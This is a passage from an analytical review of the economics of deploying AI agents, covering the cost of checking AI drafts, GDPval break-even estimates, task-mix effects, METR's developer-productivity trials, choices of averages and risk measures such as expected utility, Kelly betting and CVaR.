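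Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some guidance on using it took 26.2 minutes, but only 60% were right. They finished 11.5 minutes sooner, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if someone could find and correct a wrong answer in less than 11.5 ÷ 0.245, or about 47 minutes, which is little more than the whole task took without AI.

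### How long a worker should check

Lijo, an independent researcher and the paper's only author, also offers a mathematical model of checking. A share q of the AI's drafts contain a defect. A worker who is looking for one takes k minutes to find it on average, and has the same chance of finding it in each further minute. After V minutes of checking, the chance of having found it is

1 − e^(−V/k)

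A defect that the worker finds takes R minutes to repair, and one that escapes costs somebody D minutes later. The worker should continue as long as another minute of checking is expected to save more than a minute of later work. Solving for the best stopping point gives

V = k × ln(q ÷ q₀), where q₀ = k ÷ (D − R)

If q is below q₀, checking is not worthwhile. In Lijo's example, k is 5 minutes, R is 10 and D is 600, so q₀ is about 0.85%. The worker should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are defective, about 4 minutes if 2% are, and none if 0.5% are.

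In the first two cases, 0.85% of the finished work still contains a defect. With a better AI, the worker checks less, which cancels out the improvement in the drafts. Quality improves only once the AI is so good that the worker stops checking. Until then, the way to reduce defects in the finished work is to make them quicker to find, for example by having the AI link each figure to its source.

In the model, a worker who believes that the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does will appear to save about 12 minutes per task. Once the extra escaped defects are counted, the worker's organization loses about 33 minutes per task, provided that the true error rate is above 8.5%. The opposite mistake, believing the AI to be ten times worse than it is, wastes only about 7 minutes.

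These results rest on the strong assumptions that each draft has at most one defect that matters and that a repaired draft is sound. They also assume that the worker estimates the error rate accurately, values other people's time as much as their own, and decides in advance how long to check. If the worker instead stops at the first defect found, escapes are no longer constant. They fall from 0.77% when 10% of drafts are defective to 0.60% when 30% are, so a better AI leads to slightly worse finished work. If the chance of finding a defect changes during the search, the formula for V also fails, although overconfident workers still never check for longer or let fewer defects through.

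Lijo tested part of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings and could look up as many as nine figures. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. The reviewer checked more when told of a higher error rate, but not gradually, as the model predicts. In 96% of reviews it looked up either nothing or everything, and it switched from nothing to everything at an error rate between 2% and 5%.

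As predicted, misplaced trust let more errors through. When 30% of the drafts contained an error but the reviewer was told 3%, errors remained in 22.5% of the finished briefs, compared with none when it was told the truth. Under the time values in the reviewer's instructions, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes for missed errors. These results come from one model following those instructions and may be weak evidence about people.

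Review can also waste money. In another part of the experiment, a cheaper model wrote the briefs and Sonnet 5.5 checked them. This cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet 5.5 write the briefs alone, and neither method let any errors through.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, provides figures for the cost of reviewing professional work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as a legal brief, a slide deck or an engineering design. The tasks come from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the US economy. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared a model's work with a professional's without knowing which was which. The main result is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the experts preferred the model's work.

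OpenAI's announcement, which Lijo quotes, described frontier models as "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The speed figure compares working times, which averaged 404 minutes per task for professionals and about 4.5 for GPT-5, a ratio of 90. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that such figures leave out the effort needed to specify the task, check the result and fit it into other work.

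Patwardhan and colleagues include the cost of checking in an appendix. They assume that an expert reviews the model's work, which takes 109 minutes, and does the whole task by hand if the model's version is not good enough:

expected time = model time + review time + (1 − win rate) × time by hand

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times faster than working without the model. If the expert keeps asking the model for new attempts until one is good enough, the estimated speedup rises to 1.39 times.

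This is the break-even rule applied to time instead of money. Each success saves 404 minutes and every attempt takes 113.5 minutes, so the model must succeed in at least 28% of attempts to break even (113.5 ÷ 404). GPT-4o succeeded in 12.5% and would have made the experts slower, while o4-mini succeeded in 29.1% and would have saved them about 2% of their time.

The estimate for a single attempt may be too pessimistic, because a draft that loses to a professional's can still be usable or easy to repair. Lijo calculates that if losing drafts needed no repair, GPT-5 would make the work 3.56 times faster. The time spent on review would prevent any larger speedup.

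The estimate for repeated attempts has errors in both directions. It applies the average win rate to every task, although a model may fail some tasks however often it tries. Zellinger and Thomson criticize a similar measure for this reason. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that an expert can improve the instructions after a failed attempt and gets quicker at reviewing.

#### Later results

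Models have since improved a lot on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied in 84.9% of comparisons, compared with 38.8% for GPT-5, according to CoinGeek's *Frontier AI models rival industry experts work quality*. If the formula uses 84.9% and the same model and reviewer times, a single attempt makes the work about 2.3 times faster. More than 60% of the remaining time is review, so further gains in quality would save much less time than faster checking.

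More recent results are harder to use. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, a version of GDPval, rates models against one another using Elo, the rating system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, but the next two models are within ten points of it and the margins of error are about 26. The ratings are relative to one DeepSeek model, which is set at 1600, so they don't show how often an expert would accept the work.

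The previous version of GDPval-AA set professionals' work at roughly 1,000, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on that scale. Under the usual Elo formula, GPT-5.5 would beat the professional about 94% of the time, well above the 84.9% that OpenAI reported for the same model. A deployer should therefore be wary of converting these ratings into success rates.

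#### Severe failures and the time estimate

Patwardhan and colleagues also asked experts to rate how bad GPT-5's losing work was. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In another 23%, the expert disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. If these ratings are typical, about 1.8% of all GPT-5's work was catastrophic (3% of the 61% that lost).

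The time estimate counts each of these failures as 404 minutes of rework, the same as a badly formatted slide deck, and assumes that the reviewer always notices them. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes, which can be disproportionately expensive in some fields.

By the paper's cost figures, a task costs $361 in a professional's wages and a review costs $86, so trying GPT-5 once saves about $54 per task. If reviewers miss one catastrophic result in ten, they will miss about one for every 550 tasks. The saving disappears if each missed catastrophic result costs more than about $30,000 on average. Many tasks could never lead to a loss of that size, but a wrong diagnosis or a fraudulent filing easily could.

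### When the baseline fails too

The severity ratings cover only the model's work, so they don't show how often the professionals' work was dangerously wrong. The time estimate also assumes that a professional's work is always acceptable and needs no review. The risk of serious failures counts against an agent only to the extent that the alternative avoids them.

The shop's break-even rate of 99.0% for a $500 failure assumed that the employee never made mistakes. If the employee makes the same $500 mistake on 2% of requests, the baseline is worth −$10 per request, and the break-even rate falls to 97.0%. The agent can be slightly less reliable than the employee because it also saves labour. If the mistake costs $50,000, the labour saving hardly matters, and the break-even rate falls from 99.99% with a perfect employee to just under 98%, almost exactly the employee's own success rate.

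Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, derive a general version of this result, which they call the agency threshold. They compare an agent that carries out a task with a chatbot that helps a person do it, but the algebra is the same for any two options. The agent is preferable when

agent's success rate ≥ chatbot's success rate + extra cost of time and interruptions ÷ average cost of a failure

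If the agent costs $2 more per task in supervision and interruptions, it must succeed 10 percentage points more often than the alternative to break even when a failure costs $20, but only 0.1 points more often when a failure costs $2,000. As failures become more expensive, convenience matters less and expected value favours the more reliable option, which may be the agent. This is a derivation rather than a finding about real agents, and the paper's main data series is synthetic.

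Whether a human expert or an AI is more reliable depends on the task and can change quickly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* recounts that when researchers built GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, in late 2023, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. Within about a year, reasoning models had overtaken the experts. People are still far ahead on *EuroExec* (2026), which tests judgement on executive decisions. On 33 questions that experts also answered, with other experts marking the answers blind, the experts solved 92.4% and Claude Fable 5 solved 39.4%. With a gap of 53 percentage points, an expert who costs $100 more per decision is the better choice whenever a bad decision costs more than about $190.

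The agency threshold assumes that both options' failures cost the same on average, which may not be true. Suppose an employee makes a $100 mistake on 2% of tasks, while an agent makes a mistake on only 1%, but each costs $1,000 because the agent repeats it across many records before anyone notices. The employee's mistakes then cost $2 per task on average and the agent's cost $10, even though the agent is right more often.

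## When an agent helps on some tasks and harms on others

An agent's expected value is an average over all the tasks it receives. The average can be positive even when the agent loses money on a whole class of tasks, and it can turn negative when the mix of tasks changes, without any change to the agent. A deployer who knows the agent's value on each class can use the agent only on the classes where it makes money.

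### Two kinds of request

Suppose a shop's requests are either routine, such as a change of address, or disputes about an order. The agent succeeds on 90% of routine requests. Each success saves $5 compared with having an employee handle the request, and each failure costs $5, so the agent saves an average of $4 per routine request. Disputes take an employee longer, so a success saves $10, but a failure, such as paying a customer who was owed nothing, costs $70. The agent succeeds on 80% of disputes and loses an average of $6 on each one.

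If s is the share of routine requests, the expected value of a run is

s × $4 − (1 − s) × $6

This is positive only if more than 60% of requests are routine. The table compares a benchmark where 80% are routine with a shop where 30% are.

| Task mix | Pass rate | Value per request, agent everywhere | Agent nowhere | Agent on routine requests only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: 80% routine | 88% | $2.00 | $0 | $3.20 |
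| Shop: 30% routine | 83% | −$3.00 | $0 | $1.20 |

The change in mix lowers the pass rate by only five points but turns a gain of $2 into a loss of $3. The shop therefore has to reweight the values as well as the pass rate. It can estimate s from its past requests, but it also needs the agent's results for each class, which a single benchmark score does not provide.

Using the agent only for routine requests is best with either mix. A shop with the benchmark's mix could easily miss this, because its total would be positive. If it used the agent for all of 10,000 requests, it would earn $20,000 after losing $12,000 on disputes. Similarly, in the audit benchmark malha, the rules engine did better on one class of defect and the agents did better on the other.

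The tasks that suffer may also be done by someone other than the person using the agent. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. Coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A firm that measured only code writing would have missed the slower reviews and the higher revision rate.

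#### Task mix in published comparisons

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI Coding Agents*, analysed 7,156 pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a project's maintainers accept or reject. Five coding agents wrote them, mostly in 2025. Maintainers accepted 84% of routine upkeep, 82% of documentation changes, 66% of new features and 55% of changes meant to make a program faster. Two agents with the same acceptance rates for documentation and features could still get different overall scores. At the rates above, an agent would score 74% if half its pull requests were for documentation and the rest for new features, but 68% if only a tenth were for documentation.

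The overall ranking of agents may not hold within one type of task either. Maintainers accepted 78% of pull requests from OpenAI Codex and 62% of those from Devin, but for test-related pull requests they accepted 60% of Codex's and 65% of Devin's. That reversal could be due to chance. Pinna and colleagues compared pairs of agents on individual types of task, and only six of their 64 comparisons were statistically significant, none of them for tests. The data also come from ordinary use rather than an experiment, so differences between agents partly reflect the tools around the model and the people using them, as *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) points out. Acceptance rates are also an imperfect measure of value, since maintainers may check documentation less strictly than code.

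A deployer can avoid much of the problem by testing agents on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI did this with six models. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of its index of AI capabilities.

### Three averages of the same times

Even with the right mix of tasks, a deployer has to decide how to average them. Many studies measure how long tasks take with and without AI, and they summarize the change in different ways. Suppose AI doubles the time for a short task and cuts the time for a long one:

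| Task | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 2.0 |
| Long | 100 minutes | 60 minutes | 0.6 |

The ratio of means compares total times, 80 minutes with AI and 110 without, so AI saves 27%. The mean of ratios is the average of 2.0 and 0.6, which is 1.3, so tasks take 30% longer with AI on average. The geometric mean is the square root of 2.0 × 0.6, or about 1.10, an increase of about 10%.

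The ratio of means gives long tasks more weight because they account for more of the total hours. The geometric mean and the mean of ratios count each task equally but treat large changes differently. If AI doubles the time for one task and halves it for another, the geometric mean shows no change, while the mean of ratios shows a 25% increase.

Lijo gives an example in which most tasks are short and a few are very long, as in much office work. A task of median length takes about 10.5% longer with AI, but the effect improves steadily with length, so AI typically saves time on tasks more than about 1.4 times as long as the median. With some random variation included, AI increases time by 10.5% according to the geometric mean and 20.9% according to the mean of ratios, but reduces it by 10.4% according to the ratio of means. About 37% of the tasks are long enough that AI typically saves time,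 and they account for about three quarters of the hours.

The ratio of means is the right choice for a deployer who pays for hours, as Lijo recommends. It corresponds to expected value if every hour costs the same. Researchers often use the geometric mean because regression on the logarithm of time, a standard statistical method, estimates it. A study's headline should state which average it uses, since the choice can determine whether a tool seems to help.

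### METR's study of experienced developers

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, ran one of the best-known experiments on AI and working time. It recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The projects were large and mature, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

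Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and feature requests, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each issue. The developers completed 246 issues, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, and reported how long each one took, including any changes after review. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tools or none, so the experiment measured the effect of access to AI. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

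Developers took 19% longer to complete issues when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval: 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced the time by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts 38%.

Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting the AI, waiting for it and reviewing its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues also found that AI slowed developers more on issues they knew well, and think the size of the projects contributed to the slowdown. They consider the results compatible with large gains on small new projects or unfamiliar code. These explanations are tentative, because the study was too small to compare kinds of issue reliably.

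Using METR's published data, Lijo reproduced the 19% slowdown, which is a geometric mean. The ratio of arithmetic means shows a 24% slowdown after the same adjustment for how long developers had expected the issues to take, so the choice of average here affects only the size of the slowdown. Lijo found little evidence that the gap between the two figures comes from the length of the tasks. Times varied more with AI, and very long times raise an arithmetic mean more than a geometric mean. Without the adjustment, the ratio of means shows a 34% slowdown, because the issues with AI allowed happened to be harder. The evidence for any slowdown is also fairly weak because the study had so few developers. A method that Lijo considers better suited to small groups gives an interval for the 19% figure that just includes zero.

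### Why the trial cannot show which tasks gained

A 19% average slowdown could mean that AI slowed work on almost every issue a little, or that it helped on most issues and added a lot of time to the rest. METR's data cannot show which happened, because developers did each issue only once, either with AI or without it, and nobody knows how long the same issue would have taken the other way. Having a developer repeat an issue would not be a fair comparison, because they would already know the solution.

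A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a trial finds that tasks without AI take 10, 20, 30 or 40 minutes, in equal shares, and tasks with AI take 12, 22, 32 or 42. Two very different patterns would produce those results:

| Time without AI | Time with AI, first pattern | Time with AI, second pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 12 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 22 minutes | 12 minutes |
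| 30 minutes | 32 minutes | 22 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 42 minutes | 32 minutes |

AI helps on none of the tasks in the first pattern and on three quarters of them in the second. In both patterns, tasks take an average of two minutes longer with AI. A larger trial would not distinguish the patterns, because it would only measure the same two sets of times more precisely.

The times do set limits on the share of tasks that AI sped up. Lijo calculates that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of METR's issues, using Makarov bounds, which are the lowest and highest shares consistent with the data. This range is too wide to show whether AI slowed developers down on most tasks or helped on most and caused long delays on a few.

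A trial can still estimate the average effect for a class of tasks, such as bug fixes, if researchers define the class before randomly assigning tasks and include enough tasks in it. If the agent works alone, a deployer can learn more by giving it tasks that employees have already finished and comparing the two results for each task, provided the agent cannot see the employees' solutions.

### What METR found later

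The tools in the 2025 study are now well out of date. In August 2025, when developers were starting to use coding agents such as Claude Code, METR began a second experiment. It covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. In its February report, METR (2026) estimated that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, it estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These results again depend on the choice of average. Lijo estimates the ratio of means and finds a 25% time saving for the returning developers.

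METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger. It calls the data unreliable, mainly because many more developers than before declined to take part, not wanting to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more of them to decline. The tasks were unrepresentative too, since between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left out some that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

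Missing tasks can change the average a lot. Suppose developers hold back tasks that would take 30% of their hours without AI, and AI halves the time those tasks take. If AI saves 4% on the rest, it saves about 18% overall. The 2025 study may have had a milder version of this problem. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that they had held back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to do without AI, along with large, open-ended ones where it might have helped more.

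Records of AI use have the opposite bias, because people turn to AI for tasks where they expect it to help. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions by seven of its own technical staff in January 2026, using an AI judge to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work. The estimates implied that the staff worked between about 1.5 and 13 times faster, but METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain. In its example, a researcher who codes four times faster for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times faster over the whole day.

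#### When AI changes the mix

People also choose different tasks once they have AI, so neither the old mix of tasks nor the new one gives the right answer by itself. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who writes four documents and four pull requests in an eight-hour day, spending an hour on each. AI halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer now writes four documents and eight pull requests a day.

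The old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a 33% gain in productivity. The new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, a 50% gain. Under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the two. If value is the square root of documents times pull requests, one of METR's examples, it rises by 41%. The gap between the measures grows when AI makes one task much faster. If pull requests used to take five hours each and now take one, the gain is 67% on the old tasks, 200% on the new ones and 124% in value.

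When people do a task only because AI made it easy, the time saved can greatly overstate the value gained. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The median response was three times faster for speed, but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. These figures are self-reported, and self-reports in the 2025 experiment were off by about 40 percentage points.

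METR's latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the problem by giving everyone the same task, speeding up a program that trains an AI model. People randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight. This suggests that better models are still speeding people up, but the pilot had no group without AI, and a single task cannot show how the gain varies across the tasks in a job.

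### Consultants with GPT-4

In an experiment with management consultants, Dell'Acqua and colleagues compared tasks that suited GPT-4 with tasks that did not. METR's experiments did not make this comparison. The consultant results, first circulated in 2023, showed that on tasks GPT-4 handled well, consultants who used it took 25% less time and their work scored at least 30% higher for quality, according to Lijo's summary.

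The task that GPT-4 handled badly looked like ordinary consulting work. Consultants with GPT-4 were faster on this task too, but on average they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. Of the consultants with GPT-4, those given no guidance on using it were right 70.6% of the time, more often than those given guidance.

The consultants may have made these errors because they trusted GPT-4 too much, but Lijo notes that they may also have checked little because little was at stake. GPT-4 is several generations old, and current models may well solve the task that it failed. The experiment also doesn't show how often such tasks come up in consulting, and a firm would need to know that to judge whether GPT-4 helped overall. But the experiment is still relevant because the consultants got no sign, from the speed of their work or the look of the task,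 that GPT-4 was unsuited to it.

### Deploying by task class

A deployer who wants to use an agent only on tasks where it helps must be able to recognize those tasks before the run starts. "Disputes about an order" can work as a category, but "requests that the agent will get wrong" can't, because those are identifiable only after the run. Users' impressions are a poor guide to where an agent helps. Developers in METR's study, for example, mistakenly believed that AI had saved them time.

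Imperfect sorting can still help. If a program sorted 90% of each kind of request correctly, using the agent only on requests sorted as routine would be worth $2.76 per request with the benchmark's mix. This is less than the $3.20 from perfect sorting but more than the $2.00 from using the agent on everything. At 70% accuracy, the value would fall to $1.88, and the shop would do better not to sort at all. With the shop's own mix, the same 70% accuracy would lose 42 cents per request because too many disputes would reach the agent, and the shop would do better not to use the agent. Sorting is worthwhile only if its accuracy is above about 73% with the benchmark's mix and 78% with the shop's.

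Each class also needs enough runs. In Pinna and colleagues' data, Claude Code had the highest acceptance rate for documentation, at 92.3%, but that was 12 of 13 pull requests. A true rate of 65% could plausibly produce that result. Time savings are also hard to measure. Lijo calculates that METR's study of 246 issues was likely to detect only effects of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 issues and proportionally more developers. If a company divides a test of a few hundred tasks into ten classes, the differences it sees will mostly be due to chance.

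The noise becomes a bias if the company picks the classes with the best results. In an example from Lijo, an agent has the same 80% chance of success on every task. Testers run it ten times on each task and call a task reliable if at least nine runs succeed. By luck alone, about 38% of the tasks qualify, with an average success rate of 93% in their test runs. If the deployer uses the agent only on these tasks, it will still succeed 80% of the time, the same as on the others.

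Selecting task classes and estimating their value from the same runs can make a loss look like a profit. If a success earns $5 and a failure costs $25, the selected tasks might appear to earn about $2.86 per run when the agent will lose $1 per run on them. Evaluators can avoid this by defining the classes before the test, or by selecting them using half the runs and estimating their value from the other half. In Lijo's simulation, the second method gave the correct success rate of 80%.

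The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, split the tasks in METR's second experiment by how much time the developers expected AI to save. AI reduced working time by 12% on tasks where they expected to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the rest. A company could use such forecasts to choose tasks for AI, because they are made before the work begins. But TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying others, partly because it made the difference larger, and gives no uncertainty intervals for the two estimates. A company would have to test the same cut-off on new tasks before relying on the 12% figure.

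## When variation and large losses should change the choice

Even a deployer who knows the exact probability of every outcome has to decide whether to rank agents by expected value alone. A risk-neutral deployer does, while a risk-averse one accepts a lower expected value to make large losses rarer or smaller.

### The case for following the average

The main argument for risk neutrality is that independent gains and losses average out. With 100 times as many runs, the expected total is 100 times as large, but its standard deviation is only ten times as large. Agent A earns an average of $4.30 a run with a standard deviation of about $2, so its expected total over 10,000 requests is $43,000, with a standard deviation of about $210. An agent with similar variation that earned ten cents more per run on average would almost certainly finish ahead of it. A deployer who gave up those ten cents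 for steadier results would be paying for stability that the large number of runs already provides.

Rare large losses take much longer to average out. Suppose the shop can also buy agent C, which succeeds on 99% of refund requests, fails harmlessly on 0.99% and issues a wrong $5,000 refund on 0.01%. A run of C is worth

99% × $5 − 0.99% × $2 − 0.01% × $5,000 = $4.43

This is 13 cents more than a run of A, but the standard deviation is about $50. On average, C issues one wrong refund per 10,000 requests.

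| Wrong refunds in 10,000 requests | Probability | C's total | Difference from A's $43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | $49,300 | +$6,300 |
| 1 | 37% | $44,300 | +$1,300 |
| 2 | 18% | $39,300 | −$3,700 |
| 3 or more | 8% | $34,300 or less | −$8,700 or worse |

C therefore ends behind A about 26% of the time. The chance is still 21% over 100,000 requests and falls to about 0.5% over a million, but a shop with 1,000 requests a day would take nearly three years to handle that many.

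A large firm can cover several wrong refunds from its ordinary income, so it may well choose C and gain an average of $130,000 over a million requests. But two wrong refunds within ten days would bankrupt a small firm that has only $10,000 in reserve and spends its labour savings as they arrive. By choosing C, that firm would accept a 26% chance of bankruptcy for an average gain of $1,300. The $4.43 also leaves out the cost of bankruptcy itself. If closing the business would cost its owners more than about $5,000 on top of the refunds, expected value favours A too.

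### Expected utility

*Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954, translated from the 1738 Latin original) gives the classic account of why wealth matters. In one example, a poor man has a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Its expected value is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thinks the man could sensibly sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price.

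His solution is to average the usefulness of money, or utility, instead of the money itself:

expected utility = sum over outcomes of probability × u(wealth after the outcome)

Bernoulli assumed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, which makes u a logarithm. A gamble is then worth the certain gain that would give the same expected utility. Economists now call this the certainty equivalent. For someone with wealth w facing gains or losses x₁, x₂ and so on, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

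certainty equivalent = (w + x₁)^p₁ × (w + x₂)^p₂ × … − w

By this formula, a run of C is worth $4.24 to a firm with $10,000 and $4.43 to a firm with $1 million, while a run of A is worth $4.30 to both. C becomes the better choice once a firm has about $13,000. Bernoulli points out that the ordinary expected value is nearly right when wealth is very large compared with the amounts at stake.

The same reasoning explains why insurance can benefit both sides. Bernoulli describes a merchant whose cargo will be worth 10,000 rubles if it arrives. Five ships in 100 sink, so the expected loss is 500 rubles, but insurance costs 800. The merchant should still buy it if his other wealth is less than 5,043 rubles, and an insurer with more than 14,243 rubles should be willing to sell it.

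The main weakness of expected utility is that the result can depend heavily on a firm's utility function, which nobody knows. In the St. Petersburg game, described in Bernoulli's paper, a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and receives one ducat if that takes one toss, two if it takes two, four if it takes three, and so on. The expected value is infinite, yet few people would pay even 20 ducats to play. With logarithmic utility, the game is worth about four ducats to a player who has 100. Bernoulli also quotes the mathematician Gabriel Cramer, who valued it at 13 ducats if winnings above about 17 million add no utility, and at less than three if utility is the square root of the winnings.

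A smooth curve can also miss an important threshold. Bernoulli gave the exception of a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom, and so values them more than a poorer man would. A firm is in a similar position if its bank will recall a loan when its cash falls below a certain level.

### Losses that compound

A wrong refund costs the shop $5,000 no matter what happened on earlier runs. Losses compound when each run instead risks a share of the money left. Suppose an agent invests a firm's entire cash reserve, which is equally likely to grow by 50% or shrink by 40% each month. The expected gain is 5% a month, or about 80% over a year. But one good month and one bad month leave only 90% of the money (1.5 × 0.6), so a year with six of each leaves 53%. The firm has a 61% chance of ending the year with less than it started with. The average is high because of a few very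 lucky outcomes.

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) studied how a gambler with advance information can make money grow as fast as possible in the long run. The gambler should maximize the average logarithm of wealth after each bet, which is Bernoulli's rule with logarithmic utility. For an even-money bet with a probability p > 1/2 of winning, this means staking a fraction 2p − 1 of their wealth, or 20% if p is 60%. Staking everything would give a higher expected value on each bet, but the first loss would leave the gambler with nothing.

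Whether growth should replace utility as the basis for such choices is disputed. Peters and Gell-Mann, in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, argue for judging gambles by how wealth grows over time. Expected utility theorists object that logarithmic utility describes only one attitude to risk, and that a more cautious gambler has good reason to stake less than 20%.

Whether the average or growth is the better guide depends partly on who bears the losses. An investor who owned shares in 1,000 firms like the one above, whose results were independent, would probably earn close to the 80% average, although most of the firms would lose money. The owner of a single firm should pay more attention to growth. For agents that handle refunds or write code, the stakes mostly don't depend on earlier results, so this reasoning matters less.

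### Harm to third parties

The firm's own attitude to risk is a poor guide when somebody else bears the loss. Nicolas Bernoulli accepted his cousin Daniel's theory for a man evaluating his own prospects, but thought the case was different for a third person who, like a judge, has to evaluate them fairly.

Suppose each of agent B's wrong refunds takes $5,000 from a customer's account instead of the shop's, and the shop pays back only $50 of it. A run of B is then worth about $4.55 to the shop, more than A's $4.30, but it still loses $5.35 when everyone's losses are counted. This can easily happen. According to *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agent providers often disclaim responsibility for indirect losses, which leaves users without compensation.

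Counting all losses in the expected value corrects this error, but the total can be positive even when a few people are seriously harmed. If C's mistakes also fell on customers, the shop would earn about $49,300 over 10,000 requests, while an average of one customer would lose $5,000. A customer with $10,000 would lose half their wealth. With logarithmic utility, that is as bad as a firm with $1 million losing $500,000, although Bernoulli did not use his theory to compare losses between people.

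*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in training, where very safe responses can offset harmful ones if the limit applies only to average harm. If the shop fully compensated the customer, it would have to count the customer's loss as its own. Otherwise, the shop needs to decide what risks it may fairly impose on other people, and it can't determine that from its own tolerance for risk.

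### Failures that arrive together

Repetition also gives little protection against common-cause failures, in which one fault makes many runs fail together. Suppose C's wrong refunds all come from faulty updates. Each ten-day period has a 1% chance of a faulty update that makes C issue wrong refunds on 1% of requests, and otherwise C issues none. The overall rate is still 0.01%, and a run is still worth $4.43 on average.

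Over 10,000 requests, however, C now has a 99% chance of earning about $49,300 and a 1% chance of losing about $451,000. It ends behind A only 1% of the time, compared with 26% when the failures were independent. The small firm with $10,000 in reserve is less likely to go bankrupt in that period, but a larger firm that could absorb four wrong refunds, but not 100, is much worse off.

Xu and colleagues give a formula for the variation that remains. Suppose an insurer's average claim per customer is μ₀ in normal times and μ₁ when a shared fault occurs, which has probability q. As the number of customers grows,

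variance of the average claim → q × (1 − q) × (μ₁ − μ₀)²

If claims were independent, this variance would shrink to zero. For runs of C, the average loss from wrong refunds is $0 in normal times and $50 during a bad update, so its standard deviation stays at about $5 per run however many requests the shop handles during the period. With independent failures, it would be 50 cents over 10,000 requests and 5 cents over a million. Xu and colleagues also show that if an insurer's assets per customer are below μ₁, its probability of ruin is at least q in the limit of many customers.

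Bernoulli advised merchants to divide their goods among several ships. If one ship in ten sinks, a merchant with 4,000 ducats at home and 8,000 ducats of goods at sea should value those goods at 6,751 ducats if they are all on one ship and 7,033 if they are split between two. The benefit depends on the ships sinking independently, but one storm could sink both. Similarly, dividing requests between two agents gives little protection if both run on the same model.

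### Mean-variance rules, CVaR and fixed limits

Some rules replace the utility function with a single number, such as a penalty per unit of variance or a limit on the probability of harm. The choice between A and C can depend on that number.

| Rule | Agent A | Agent C | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean − 0.00001 × variance | $4.30 | $4.41 | C |
| Mean − 0.0003 × variance | $4.30 | $3.68 | A |
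| CVaR, worst 10% of runs | $2.00 loss | $0.70 loss | C |
| CVaR, worst 5% of runs | $2.00 loss | $6.40 loss | A |
| CVaR, worst 1% of runs | $2.00 loss | $51.98 loss | A |
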